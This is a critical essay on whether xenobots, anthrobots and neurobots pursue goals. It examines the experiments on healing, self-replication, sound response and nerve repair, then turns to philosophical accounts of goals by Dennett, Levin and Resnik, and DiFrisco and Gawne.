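*Wetware network-based AI* also describes "environmental memory" as emerging from the xenobots' own biology. The memory that Blackiston and colleagues demonstrated came from a light-sensitive protein they had added, which records exposure to one wavelength. This is useful engineering, but the protein is memory only in the sense that photographic film is.

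Healing is more impressive. Blackiston and colleagues cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, the wounds closed completely within 15 minutes, the bodies became round again and none died. That is enough for a goal in the minimal sense, but it is unclear whether the goal is the round shape of the whole body or only an unbroken surface.

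Experiments with other shapes suggest that xenobots restore an unbroken surface rather than a particular shape. While developing the 2020 designs, Kriegman and colleagues found that notches narrower than about 100 micrometres tended to close as the tissue contracted, whereas wider ones lasted. In later work they burned away enough tissue to turn balls into C-shapes. The cut edges healed within an hour, and the xenobots stayed C-shaped for the rest of their lives. If the tissue had been aiming for a ball, it should have tried to restore one, but it sealed whatever shape was left. Skin cells that pull together and stick to their neighbours would produce both results without any record of what the whole body should look like. Slicing a healed C-shape halfway through, well away from its opening, would be informative, although ordinary wound closure could also explain a recovery of the C. If a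 C that someone had pressed shut reopened, local contraction would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Do xenobots reproduce?

Xenobots push loose particles into heaps as they swim. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, replaced the particles with living cells. They left 12 xenobots for 20 hours in a dish 60 millimetres across with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. Some of the cells ended up in piles and stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new ciliated balls that swam. Some of these offspring made further piles when the researchers gave them more loose cells.

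In dishes without xenobots, no offspring formed at any concentration of cells. The piles of cells therefore depend on the xenobots' movement. This control does not show what kind of movement is necessary, because nothing was swimming in those dishes. A stricter comparison would use magnets to randomly move plastic beads the size of xenobots.

The team's own simulation comes close to such a comparison and works as a null model. It placed nine virtual xenobots among 1,262 virtual loose cells. It represented cilia as pushes, in any horizontal direction, on the surface blocks of each body. Loose cells could drift and rotate, and they stuck together when they collided. As the paper describes it, the model included no sensing, no signals between bodies and no target. Piles still formed, although a virtual xenobot could affect a loose cell only by touching it, directly or through other cells.

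A target did exist, but it was in the search program that designed the bodies. The program gave each design the score

*f* = *s*/*p* + *g*

where *g* is the number of generations of offspring, *s* is the size of the largest pile at the end and *p* is the size that a pile needs in order to become a swimmer. The first term gives partial credit to designs that almost managed another generation. In 49 separate searches, the program altered only the shape of the original parents. The best shape that the researchers could actually build was a C, whose open mouth catches loose cells and carries them along.

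The living C-shapes also outperformed the balls:

| Parents | Dishes | Loose cells per mm² | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 5 | 25 to 150 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C-shapes | 3 | 61, 61, 91 | 2, 3, 4 |

A fungal infection ended the C-shape run that reached only two generations. The ball run that reached two had the densest supply of cells of any dish, so a larger supply of cells doesn't explain the C-shapes' advantage. Kriegman and colleagues report *P* = 0.019 for the difference. A direct count gives a probability of 0.036, because 2 of the 56 ways of choosing three of the eight dishes give a result at least this favourable to the C-shapes. That is reasonable evidence, though from a very small experiment. In a University of Vermont press release, Kriegman spoke of C-shaped parents whose line extended to great-great-grandchildren, which happened in one of the three C-shape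 dishes.

"Replication" may also suggest more copying than took place. The offspring of C-shaped parents were balls, though larger ones, because a C gathers bigger piles. Across the eight dishes, the size of the first offspring closely tracked the number of generations that followed (a rank correlation of 0.93). In the lines that began with balls, the offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation until they could no longer swim. People also did much of the work, moving the offspring to a clean dish, washing away stray cells, waiting five or six days, picking out the 12 largest and supplying them with fresh material.

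In another set of simulations, the program kept the bodies as ordinary balls and added walls to the dish to guide their random movement. This also increased the number of generations. If reshaping the dish improves reproduction as reshaping the body does, the process seems to result from how moving objects and loose cells happen to meet.

The mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that could build copies of itself required a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint describing all three. Kriegman and colleagues write that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to these parts. The blueprint would have been the obvious candidate for the inner representation that Okasha's proposal requires.

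Living xenobots may still sense loose cells and respond to them, but they need not do so to make piles. The simulation also leaves out how a pile develops into a new xenobot. Once a virtual pile was larger than 108 blocks, the modellers counted it as an offspring and gave it random pushes of its own. In the dish, the cells have to stick together, pack into a ball, become skin and grow cilia. They do this reliably from a messy starting point, so if any part of replication is goal-directed in the minimal sense, it is this part. The goal would then belong to the offspring's cells rather than to the parents that pushed them together.

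### Gene activity and sound

In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) asked whether cells use their genes differently once they are free of the embryo. They compared week-old xenobots with frog embryos of the same age. After excluding genes that are active in ordinary embryonic skin, they found 537 that were more active in the xenobots than in the embryos. Some are involved in stress, immunity and metabolism. The researchers were surprised that one group is associated with the perception of sound and vibration.

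Each of seven xenobots sat in a dish on top of a loudspeaker for ten minutes of silence, ten minutes of a 300 hertz tone, and ten more minutes of silence. During the tone, they stopped circling, moved in straighter lines or wide arcs, and reached higher peak speeds (*P* < 0.01). They went back to circling after the tone ended.

Pai and colleagues used two controls. Nine xenobots that were one day old and had no cilia yet did not move at all, so the vibration wasn't just shaking the bodies along. Five embryos, which glide by means of cilia, showed no significant change, so the researchers infer that the tone does not affect cilia in general. This second inference is weaker because the embryos, unlike the xenobots, had been treated with tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks sensory-motor responses, to stop them from using their muscles. The drug might have kept an embryo that could hear the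 tone from reacting to it, and giving the xenobots the same dose would help test this. An embryo also has a different size and shape, so a slight change in how its cilia beat might have less effect on its path.

Even if the response is real and specific to xenobots, a fixed reaction is enough to explain it: vibration changes how the cilia beat, which changes the xenobot's path until the vibration stops. Pai and colleagues did not identify the mechanism or test whether the newly active genes are responsible. A fixed reaction doesn't explain why these cells became sensitive to vibration, but being sensitive to something is not the same as having a goal. The experiment would bear on goals if the dish had a loud side and a quiet side and the xenobots kept ending up on the same side, even after someone moved them to the other.

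The paper appeals to goals more directly when explaining why xenobots differ from one another. Gene activity seemed to vary much more among xenobots than among embryos, and Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells may be exploring possible patterns of activity in order to adapt to their new situation. They also mention other possible explanations, such as differences in the xenobots' histories.

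Part of the difference comes from the calculation. The researchers pooled 50 xenobots or 10 embryos in each sample and took three samples of each kind. To estimate how much individuals vary, they multiplied the variation between samples by the square root of the number of individuals in each. The resulting standard deviation, divided by the mean, averaged 2.61 for xenobots and 1.25 for embryos. Dividing these figures by √50 and √10 gives the variation between samples, 0.37 for xenobots and 0.40 for embryos, so on average the xenobot samples varied no more than the embryo samples. The multiplication is correct if samples differ only because they contain different individuals. If whole batches differ, perhaps because of how someone handled them, it exaggerates the variation among xenobots more than twice as much as the variation among embryos. It would be better to measure single xenobots before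 asking what their cells are exploring for.

### Adding nerve cells

If xenobots without nerves show little sign of goals, adding nerves might change that. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) placed clumps of nerve-cell precursors inside animal caps before the caps closed. The resulting "neurobots" grew nerve fibres, some of which reached towards the surface, and the implanted cells were electrically active, judging by their calcium signals.

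The researchers filmed 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary xenobots for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in distance travelled, average speed or the share of the well they covered. But neurobots were idle less often, and their paths were more complex (*P* = 0.039). The complexity measure counts the distinct rhythms in a path. A steady circle scores 1, a path with several rhythms scores more, and a construct that doesn't move scores 0. Six of the ordinary xenobots didn't move, compared with one neurobot, so some of the difference in complexity may reflect how many in each group were active.

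The neurobots' more complex paths could be explained without nerve signals. Neurobots were larger and longer than ordinary xenobots, and they had fewer cilia-bearing cells for their surface area. Each of these differences could alter a swimmer's path, although neither size nor roundness was correlated with path complexity. Fotowat and colleagues also built sham neurobots, whose implanted cells had not had time to start developing into neural cells. Their paths were also somewhat more complex than those of ordinary xenobots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the neurobots, those with more nerve fibres did not have reliably more complex paths.

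A drug test gives better evidence that the nerves matter. Pentylenetetrazole causes seizures in animals by blocking one type of receptor for the signalling chemical GABA. It made the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots simpler, which was unexpected because they have no nerve cells. Mucus-producing cells in frog skin also have GABA receptors, so the drug may have acted through them. Most of the 16 neurobots moved in more complex paths when given the drug, and the difference between the groups was significant (*P* = 0.01). Nerve activity may be counteracting the drug's effect on the skin, or the nerves may have changed the skin as it developed. Fotowat and colleagues say they have not yet linked nerve activity to movement. They could film the nerve cells clearly only in flattened neurobots, which hardly swam.

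If later work does establish the link, it would show that nerves influence how a neurobot moves, but it wouldn't show that the neurobot is trying to get anywhere. A complicated path isn't evidence of a goal. James's Romeo looks purposeful because he would have taken a different path if the wall had been elsewhere. Nobody put obstacles in the neurobots' way, and they had no particular place to go.

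### The argument from novelty

Levin and his co-workers base much of their case on the novelty of xenobots. Biologists usually use natural selection to explain why an organism's parts and behaviour suit some end: ancestors with those traits left more descendants. But no population of free-swimming balls of frog skin ever competed to swim, heal or pile up loose cells, yet the cells form a coherent, moving body within days, with an unaltered genome. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin draw two paths from one frog genome, one to a tadpole and the other to a xenobot. Pai and colleagues describe living things as solving "evolutionarily novel problems". The argument is that if selection for being a xenobot can't explain what xenobots do, cells must have a more general ability to reach workable ends in unfamiliar circumstances.

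The reply is that selection did shape these capacities, but in frogs. Frog embryos whose skin failed to seal a wound would have died, and the cilia on that skin already beat in normal development. Biologists have long used animal caps to grow ciliated skin in a dish. *Biological Robots* explains xenobots' more formal name, "reconfigurable organisms", by comparing their cells to robot modules that people can detach and rearrange. A module that could move before being rearranged will probably still move afterwards. Similarly, a frog's heart keeps beating for a while in a dish of salt water. Selection never favoured beating in a dish, but it did favour hearts that generate their own beat, so nobody takes this as evidence that hearts can solve new problems.

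The reply seems right for swimming and healing. Explaining replication also takes some physics, because swimmers push loose cells together and sticky cells stay together. The reply accounts less well for the response to sound. If further controls confirm that embryos of the same age don't respond, the cells have acquired a sensitivity they wouldn't have shown in their usual place. Even so, the genes involved are frog genes with their own history, and Pai and colleagues found that the genes more active in xenobots tend to be evolutionarily old.

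Levin is right that cells whose capacities evolved for one body can build a quite different one that holds together, and that nobody could have predicted this from the genome. This is a real discovery about how flexible development is. It doesn't show that the new body has a goal, because a behaviour that nobody selected for could just as well be a by-product. Selection never favoured chess playing or the sound of a heartbeat as such, yet only the chess player has a goal, so the absence of selection can't show whether a behaviour has one. On present evidence, the xenobots' piles of loose cells are more like the sound of a heartbeat, since a simulation without goals produces them too.

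## Do anthrobots repair nerve tissue because they aim to?

When researchers laid clusters of anthrobots across a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells, the nerve cells grew across the gap underneath. This seems more purposeful than pushing loose cells into heaps, and news reports soon described tiny robots that heal wounds. But the researchers had put the clusters on the scratch themselves, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether anthrobots would go to damaged tissue if they had a choice.

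### From the windpipe to the dish

The lining of a human airway has cilia that sweep mucus out of the lungs. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) took adult donors' cells that can grow into such a lining and turned them into swimmers without altering the cells' genes.

The researchers first spread the cells through a gel. Over two weeks, some of the cells grew into hollow balls with cilia lining the inside, much as they line a windpipe. These balls couldn't swim. The researchers dissolved the gel, moved the balls into a watery medium in dishes that cells don't easily stick to, and added retinoic acid every other day. Within a week, many balls had cilia on the outside and were moving.

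Removing the gel seems to turn the balls inside out. In the gel, the cells at the base of the lining are on the outside, so the cilia point into the cavity. Gumuskaya and colleagues expected that without the gel these base cells would move inwards and ciliated cells would take their place. Stained samples were consistent with this, with far more ciliated cells on the surface by day 7. A drug that stops cilia from beating sharply reduced movement.

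The 2023 paper says that each anthrobot begins as a single cell, but this turned out to be only partly true. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) photographed 28 of them in the gel every two days. Sixteen never grew beyond a single cell, nine formed when growing balls merged, and only three grew from one cell without merging.

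Other laboratories have used different methods to grow very similar balls from the same kind of cell, also with cilia on the outside. They call them airway organoids (small laboratory models of an organ) and use them to study the lung. Someone who first hears these balls called organoids is probably less likely to ask what they are trying to do.

### Shapes and paths

Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 micrometres across, swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second and live for about 45 to 60 days. Roughly half of the 2,281 balls that Gumuskaya and colleagues checked never moved during the three weeks after leaving the gel.

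To classify the movements of those that did, the team filmed 197 anthrobots for five hours and cut the recordings into 42,235 periods of 30 seconds. They set aside 23,711 periods, or 56%, as inactive. A clustering program sorted the rest into four types:

| Movement | Share of active periods | Chance that the next period is of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 36% | 80.0% |
| Circles | 32% | 92.1% |
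| Wide curves | 19% | 75.3% |
| Mixed | 13% | 39.6% |

At these rates, a spell of circling would last about six minutes on average. Direct switches between circles and straight lines were rare, at 0.2% to 0.3%.

The team also stained 350 anthrobots and compared them on eight measures of shape and cilia. They fell into three types: small smooth balls covered in cilia, larger irregular bodies covered in cilia, and larger irregular bodies with cilia bunched on one side. Of the anthrobots that never moved, 62% were small smooth balls. Among 28 swimmers with a known path, about 85% of those that went straight had irregular bodies covered in cilia, and 88% of those that circled had cilia bunched on one side.

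Simple mechanics would explain this pattern. When cilia cover a ball evenly, their pushes largely cancel out, so it stays put or wiggles. Uneven pushing makes the body circle, as it probably does in xenobots. Gumuskaya and colleagues suggest that the pushes cancel out on evenly covered bots, though they stress that they have shown a correlation and not yet a cause. *AggreBots*, which is about constructs assembled from pieces of ciliated tissue, likewise attributes a biobot's movement to its cells and their arrangement.

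Anthrobots may still also respond to their surroundings. In 2025 Gumuskaya and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know the rules governing how anthrobots move, and that studies of whether anthrobots follow gradients or learn were under way.

### The scratched sheet

For the wound experiments, Gumuskaya and colleagues grew nerve cells derived from human stem cells into a sheet one cell thick, then scraped away a long strip.

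In a first experiment, the researchers placed single anthrobots in scratches 400 to 1,000 micrometres wide and filmed them. They analysed 17 of more than 30 recordings, leaving out those with poor tracking and those in which the anthrobot never touched the edge. Anthrobots that circled more, or swam faster, spent more of their time in contact with tissue. The strongest circlers skidded on the spot or veered off. In a subset of 13, the path followed the edge best when the anthrobot circled a moderate amount (*P* = 0.006). But the researchers had excluded from this subset anthrobots that circled very little or very strongly, and those that often went backwards or round and round in the scratch. The result describes how some anthrobots move along an edge once they are there, and it can't show that anthrobots in general tend to follow edges.

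The researchers considered using smooth plastic channels for this experiment but chose living tissue because it was more realistic. Testing both would have been useful, because if anthrobots follow a plastic groove just as well as a scratch, their route along the scratch has nothing to do with damage.

The finding that nerve tissue grew comes from a second experiment, which used "superbots". These are larger clumps that form when many young anthrobots share a small dish, bump into each other and fuse. The researchers placed the superbots at arbitrary points along scratches 150 to 500 micrometres wide, so that each one spanned the full width of the scratch.

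In five of the ten trials, the superbot stayed in contact with both sides for all three days, and the gap beneath it closed each time. By day 3, the density of nerve tissue under the superbots did not differ significantly from that of the unscratched sheet (*P* = 0.37). It was much higher than in the open scratch, whether nearby (*P* = 0.006) or further away (*P* = 0.005).

The open parts of the scratch served as one control. For the other, the researchers left a piece of agarose, a seaweed jelly, on scratches for four days to see whether an object alone would have the same effect, but nothing grew. They did not report tests with dead anthrobots, immobile ones, other living cells, or fluid in which anthrobots had grown.

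The striking contrast with the rest of the scratch makes a real effect likely. But the paper gives tissue densities only for the five trials in which the bridge held. If the gap also closed in some of the others, a continuous bridge isn't necessary, and if it never did, the overall success rate was one half. Causation could also partly run the other way, since new tissue growing underneath might have helped hold a superbot in place. With five samples, the lack of a significant difference from intact tissue is weak evidence for the paper's claim of "full" recovery.

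### What closed the gap?

The data don't rule out that anthrobots seek out damage, but they can be explained without such a tendency. Researchers placed each superbot in a scratch, and the single anthrobots also started inside one, so neither had to find the damage.

Researchers could test for a goal by releasing anthrobots midway between a scratched sheet and an intact one. If the anthrobots kept ending up at the scratch, and returned after being moved away, they would have a goal in the minimal sense. The dish should also include a groove of the same shape in undamaged material, because swimmers can get caught in a groove without detecting anything. Even a clear preference for scratches would not show that anthrobots go there to repair them. Researchers should also check whether they leave once the gap has closed, and whether they stay if someone keeps it open.

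**The anthrobots released something that promotes growth.** This remains possible. The sharp boundary of the effect counts somewhat against a substance that spreads freely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a round source of radius *a* steadily releases a substance into still fluid, and nothing breaks it down. At a distance *r* from the centre, the concentration relative to that at the surface is

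*c*(*r*)/*c*(*a*) = *a*/*r*

The researchers measured the open scratch no closer than one bridge length from the new tissue. If the bridge was about as wide as the superbot, the nearest measured area began at *r* = 3*a*, where the concentration would still be a third of the maximum. Some extra growth should occur there, unless nerve cells respond only above a threshold, or the substance breaks down quickly or sticks to nearby material. Many growth-promoting proteins do stick, so the calculation is inconclusive.

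The direct test is to apply the fluid without the anthrobots. *Hypoxia preconditioned serum (HPS) and platelet-rich plasma (PRP) promote proliferation* describes a test of this type, which applied blood-derived fluids to scratched layers of nerve tumour cells. It included plain medium as a negative control and a known nerve growth factor as a positive one. After 48 hours the gaps were more than 96% closed in nearly all conditions, including plain medium. Two of the fluids slowed closure at their highest concentration. Tumour cells divide and spread much more readily than mature nerve cells, but the result shows why these tests need an untreated scratch for comparison.

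**The anthrobots may have acted as a physical bridge.** The agarose control rules out the possibility that any object lying on the scratch would do, but not that a bridge with the right surface would. Nerve fibres need something to hold on to as they grow, and plain agarose offers cells very little. The researchers had coated their dishes with laminin, a protein that nerve cells attach to, before growing the sheet. Scraping may have removed some of the coating along with the cells, and airway cells make their own laminin. A superbot could then help just by covering bare plastic with something that fibres can grip. This is speculation, but laying laminin-coated agarose across a scratch would be an easy way to test it.

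**The nerve cells filled the gap themselves.** In one sense they certainly did, because a stain for a protein found in nerve cells showed nerve tissue there. But they evidently needed help, since the uncovered parts of the same scratches stayed open. This explanation can therefore be combined with either of the previous two, with the superbot supplying a substance or a surface and the nerve cells growing. If anything in the dish had the goal of reconnecting the tissue, in the minimal sense of "goal", the growing nerve fibres would be better candidates than the superbot lying on top of them.

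There is one more possibility to separate from these. Beating cilia stir the fluid, which might bring nutrients to the nerve cells or carry waste away. Three experiments would distinguish the mechanisms, if only one of them is at work:

| Experiment | Released substance | Suitable surface | Stirring by cilia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid from an anthrobot culture, without anthrobots | Gap closes | Stays open | Stays open |
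| Dead superbot with its surface preserved | Stays open | Gap closes | Stays open |
| Living superbot whose cilia don't beat | Gap closes | Gap closes | Stays open |

Testing anthrobots whose cilia don't beat is difficult. The drug that stops cilia acts on a motor protein that nerve cells also use, so it might directly prevent nerve growth. Anthrobots that never swim are easy to obtain, but their cilia may still beat. It would also help to test a living clump of a very different tissue. If that also leads to repair, the effect doesn't depend on anything special about anthrobots.

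### How anthrobots recover from damage

Anthrobots also recover from their own injuries. In 2025 Gumuskaya and colleagues stabbed 23 of them with a hypodermic needle and filmed them afterwards. Sixteen returned to their original shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover.

Like the xenobots' healing, this is enough for a goal in the minimal sense, but the timing suggests a fairly simple process. The bodies flexed and recovered within 10 to 20 minutes, then made no further progress in up to 72 hours of filming, even if the recovery was incomplete. Anthrobots that the needle cut in two stayed in two pieces. A dented rubber ball behaves much like this, although living cells may also pull on their neighbours to close a wound. The researchers think self-repair probably comes from how this type of tissue generally behaves, since no population of anthrobots ever evolved the ability to heal.

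Gumuskaya and colleagues use the language of agency more freely to explain another finding. Chemical marks on DNA change with age, and by this measure the cells of one 21-year-old donor became younger when they formed anthrobots. The main text gives a fall from 25 years to 18.7 (25%), but a figure legend gives 23.7 and 19.1 (19%). The same cells grown as a flat sheet did not become younger. Gumuskaya and colleagues suggest that the cells weigh conflicting evidence about whether they belong to an adult or an embryo, and propose ways to change the "cells' internal model of their own age". They did not look for such a model. They also mention that growing cells in three dimensions can reduce signs of ageing. That fits the result from the flat sheet and doesn't require the cells to infer anything.

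The 2025 paper suggests that anthrobots might secrete molecules that promote their own healing and also benefit nearby tissue. It cites the repair of scratched nerve tissue in 2023 as an earlier case of such a benefit, but reports no new experiment on nerve tissue. The 2023 paper left the mechanism open, and no later study seems to have identified it.

### From "placed" to "spontaneously"

The 2023 paper states clearly in its results section that the researchers put the superbots on the scratches, but its discussion says more loosely that cells from the windpipe "will move over and heal neural tissues". That sentence combines the results of two experiments. The single anthrobots moved along scratches, but the paper reports no healing by them, and the superbots that were followed by healing had not travelled to the scratch.

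Tufts University's *Scientists Build Tiny Biological Robots from Human Cells* fairly puts "wounds" in quotation marks and says that anthrobots encourage nerve cells to grow across damage "in a lab dish". Several outlets printed a statement in which Levin said that the cells can "move on their own and encourage neuron growth across a region of damage". Both claims are true, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the anthrobots travel to the damage.

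Some journalists wrote as if anthrobots aim to repair nerve tissue. According to Courthouse News, the superbot "wiggled its way into the wound". Freethink's *Tiny biobots surprise their creators by healing wound* correctly reported that the team placed the anthrobots on part of the scratch and that the uncovered gaps did not fill. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tiny 'Robots' Made From Human Cells Show Wound-Healing Potential* was also careful, at least in its title. Scientific American's headline, *Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own and Heal Wounds*, presented the anthrobots as the healers.

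*Robots Built from Human Tissue*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes the damaged nerve tissue as a problem that the anthrobot cells "had to contend with". The damage may have been a problem for the nerve cells, but nothing in the experiment suggests that an open scratch makes any difference to an anthrobot.

Later reports state the claim more firmly. In 2026, Technology Networks' *Researchers Create Cell “Neurobots” With Functional Nervous Systems* credited anthrobots with an "ability to heal neural wounds in vitro", and Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* said that they "spontaneously start repairing damaged neural tissue". The evidence for both statements still appears to be the ten superbots of 2023, five of which stayed where the researchers had put them.

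## Is a goal in the system or in the description?

Two people can agree on every measurement in the anthrobot experiments and still disagree about whether anything in the dish had a goal. One may think of a goal as something in the system that researchers could find if they knew where to look. The other may think of it as a way of describing the system, worth using only if it helps. More data on biobots won't settle this, because the two don't agree on what the data would have to show.

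A household thermostat is a good test case because nobody disagrees about how it works. Any disagreement about whether it has a goal must therefore come from different ideas of what a goal is.

### Patterns that help people predict

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to work it out from physics. The second is to assume that the thing will do what it is for, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would make sense for it to do. Anyone who plays chess can predict this way that a chess program will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could work out the move from the program's circuits.

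Dennett didn't regard this as a convenient fiction. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern exists in a set of data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Suppose someone records a room's temperature and whether the boiler is on, once a minute for a day. Listing the boiler's states takes 1,440 binary digits. Anyone who has the temperatures could instead write "it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" and list the minutes when this gives the wrong state, perhaps because the switch stuck. Identifying each of those minutes takes 11 digits, which are enough to distinguish 2,048 minutes. The goal description therefore saves space if it is wrong for fewer than about 130 minutes, or slightly fewer when its own length is included. So a pattern can be real without being perfect, and it would exist even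 if nobody had kept a record.

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth, including those in a stockbroker's finger as he phones in an order. He thought they would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This is a good argument that a goal can belong to a description and still be a fact about the world.

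The thermostat's pattern is real by this standard, but it isn't clear that it is a pattern of *wanting*. "The switch closes below 20 °C" is just as short as "it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" and makes the same predictions. Describing a system by its goal shortens the description more when the system can reach that goal in many ways. "She wants to post a letter" covers walking round the wall, taking the car and asking a neighbour, whereas a list of movements would need a separate entry for each. Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a system that really represents the world, so on his view the thermostat just barely has a goal.

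A harder problem is that successful prediction doesn't show what has the goal. People watching Heider and Simmel's film could predict that the large triangle would go after the small one, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard moved according to the experimenters' plan. The science writer Philip Ball makes this point in *A response to 'Biological agency'* to defend the viewers, who rightly detect a goal but may attribute it to the wrong thing. With biobots, people disagree about what the goal should be attributed to. Someone could predict a muscle-driven xenobot's path quite well by supposing that it wants to cover ground, even though it was its designers who wanted that.

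Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right. If so, there may be no final answer to whether xenobots have goals.

In their 2020 Aeon essay, *Cognition all the way down*, Dennett and Levin treated cells and tissues as agents. In a passage that Ball quotes, they say that such agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds", but do need a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, beginning with self-preservation. On a strict reading, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it does nothing to preserve itself. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, a critic of Levin, puts much more weight on self-preservation. A blog post, *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), predicted that people who think all living things are conscious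 would object to the caveat about consciousness.

### Goals as hypotheses about what works

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), or TAME, Levin turned the stance into a programme for experimenters. He and the philosopher David Resnik have since defended it in a two-part article. Part One reviews older theories of purpose and several experiments. In Part Two of *Mind Everywhere* (2026), they say that a goal exists whenever tools that assume goals, such as control theory or behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling a system.

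On this view, a claim about goals is a hypothesis about how best to deal with a system. Levin and Resnik arrange systems along a "spectrum of persuadability". Only physical intervention will change what a clock does. A dog responds to training, and a person may respond to an argument. Researchers should test which methods work on a cell rather than assume that it belongs near the clock or near the dog.

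Suppose a householder wants to keep a room at 22 °C for a week, and the boiler needs to fire four times an hour. Working the boiler by hand would mean switching it on and off 672 times. Someone who knows that the thermostat has a setting can turn the dial once. Levin and Resnik regard getting a large result from little effort as a reliable sign that one has found the right level at which to deal with a system. The ball in the bowl has no dial, so to make it settle somewhere else one has to tilt or reshape the bowl.

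Levin and Resnik count a thermostat as an agent but not a chunk of granite, because an agent needs at least persistence and plasticity. As Nagel's critics noticed, a ball in a bowl has both, so excluding it requires another criterion. Levin and Resnik also say that agents expend energy to reach their goals, which would probably exclude the ball.

Levin and Resnik's biological examples have the same form as the dial. In one, researchers treated the place where a vertebrate had lost a leg for 24 hours, and a leg grew back over the next year and a half. Nobody could have directed that growth cell by cell. Levin and Resnik accept that some mechanism underlies every result like this, but they say knowing the genes and proteins was not enough to discover what the cells could do. Experimenters made these discoveries by treating tissue as something that solves problems.

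Usefulness doesn't show that a goal exists if it consists only of getting a large, orderly result from a small input. One finger can topple ten thousand dominoes into an elaborate picture, though the dominoes have no goal. If someone removed a few dominoes, the toppling would stop at the gap, whereas a growing leg might make up for missing cells. The ratio of effort to result therefore has to be combined with the older test of disturbing the system.

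Another difficulty is that false ideas can be productive. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while assuming that heat is a fluid that passes through the engine without loss. His result still holds, although physicists later abandoned the fluid theory.

Levin and Resnik could reply that they never claimed a goal was a thing like a fluid. They describe the detection of agency as fallible, empirical and "observer-dependent (not objective)". This position is consistent, but it makes their claim much more modest than it sounds. Such experiments can establish only that researchers get further by treating cells as if they had goals. If that is all it means for a cell to have a goal, a cell could acquire one because control theorists had improved their tools, even though nothing in the cell had changed. If the tools only reveal a goal the cell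 already had, then having a goal must consist in something other than the tools' usefulness.

Xenobots don't yet do well by this standard. The most successful predictions about them came from simulations that included shape, muscle and random pushes but no goals. Levin and Resnik still list the xenobots' replication as an example of an agent finding a new way to its goal when the usual one is unavailable. Their claim would be stronger if a goal of reproducing correctly predicted something that the simulation of pushed and drifting cells gets wrong.

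They answer several objections, including the charge that they would throw out theories that work. They reply that they are pluralists, and that the best explanation of homeostasis (keeping a condition such as temperature steady) may not need to mention agency. This is an odd concession, because their example of a simple agent keeps a temperature steady.

Another objection is that cells merely follow the rules of chemistry. Levin and Resnik reply that human beings do too. They are right, so a chemical explanation does not rule out intelligence. But their reply gives no reason to think that any particular chemical system is intelligent. In their view, that has to be tested by experiment.

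Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, are more cautious about the benefits of explaining things in terms of goals. Such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they risk leaving things out. For example, a guest only needs to know that the thermostat "wants 20 °C", but an electrician repairing it needs to know about the switch.

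### Does talk of agency explain anything?

James DiFrisco objects to applying the word "agency" to all of life. He and Richard Gawne argue that biologists already have two good kinds of explanation, which leave nothing for agency to explain. Mechanisms explain how a process works, and natural selection explains why organisms have mechanisms that suit their needs.

Biologists can describe the signals that start clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells after a cut in the skin, and selection explains why those signals have roughly the right strengths. DiFrisco and Gawne say we learn nothing more from being told that the tissue has the goal of healing. That claim doesn't predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in some tumours, or explain why.

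DiFrisco and Gawne also think that many attributions of goals are circular. If a stem cell dies instead of turning into a specialised cell, was dying its goal? When behaviour is the only evidence for a goal, the goal can't explain the behaviour. They ask for some detectable feature other than the outcome, and doubt that anyone can supply one without appealing to natural selection. They argue that talk of agency seems to add something to a description of behaviour only because it implicitly relies on human psychology. Words like "choice" and "self-determination" make sense for people, who can report what they want, but lose their meaning when applied to algae.

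Critics are also unconvinced by Levin's idea of a continuum from cells to people. They argue that the wingless ancestors of birds couldn't fly at all, and that saying they flew to a lesser degree would not help to explain flight. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that evolution *must* have produced goals gradually. But other abilities do come in degrees. A patch of light-sensitive cells can see a little, and eyes evolved from such patches. The dispute is about whether goals are more like flight or more like sight.

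DiFrisco and Gawne recognise only two kinds of goal, those that amount to adaptation and those that an animal represents in its mind. A thermostat has neither, so they would presumably say that the householder has a goal and the thermostat has a mechanism. Yet the thermostat passes their own test better than the stem cell does. Its setting isn't a product of natural selection, and anyone can detect it separately from the outcome by reading the dial before the boiler has done anything. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that the setting means something only because a person chose it, which would make their objection about whose goal it is rather than whether there is evidence of one.

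In his reply, Ball accuses them of a category error for treating agency as a rival explanation when it is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Ice melts because the jostling of its molecules overcomes the bonds between them, and nobody concludes that melting isn't real. Photosynthesis likewise consists only of the absorption of light and a series of chemical reactions. Ball argues that agency is real in the same sense and arises from mechanisms.

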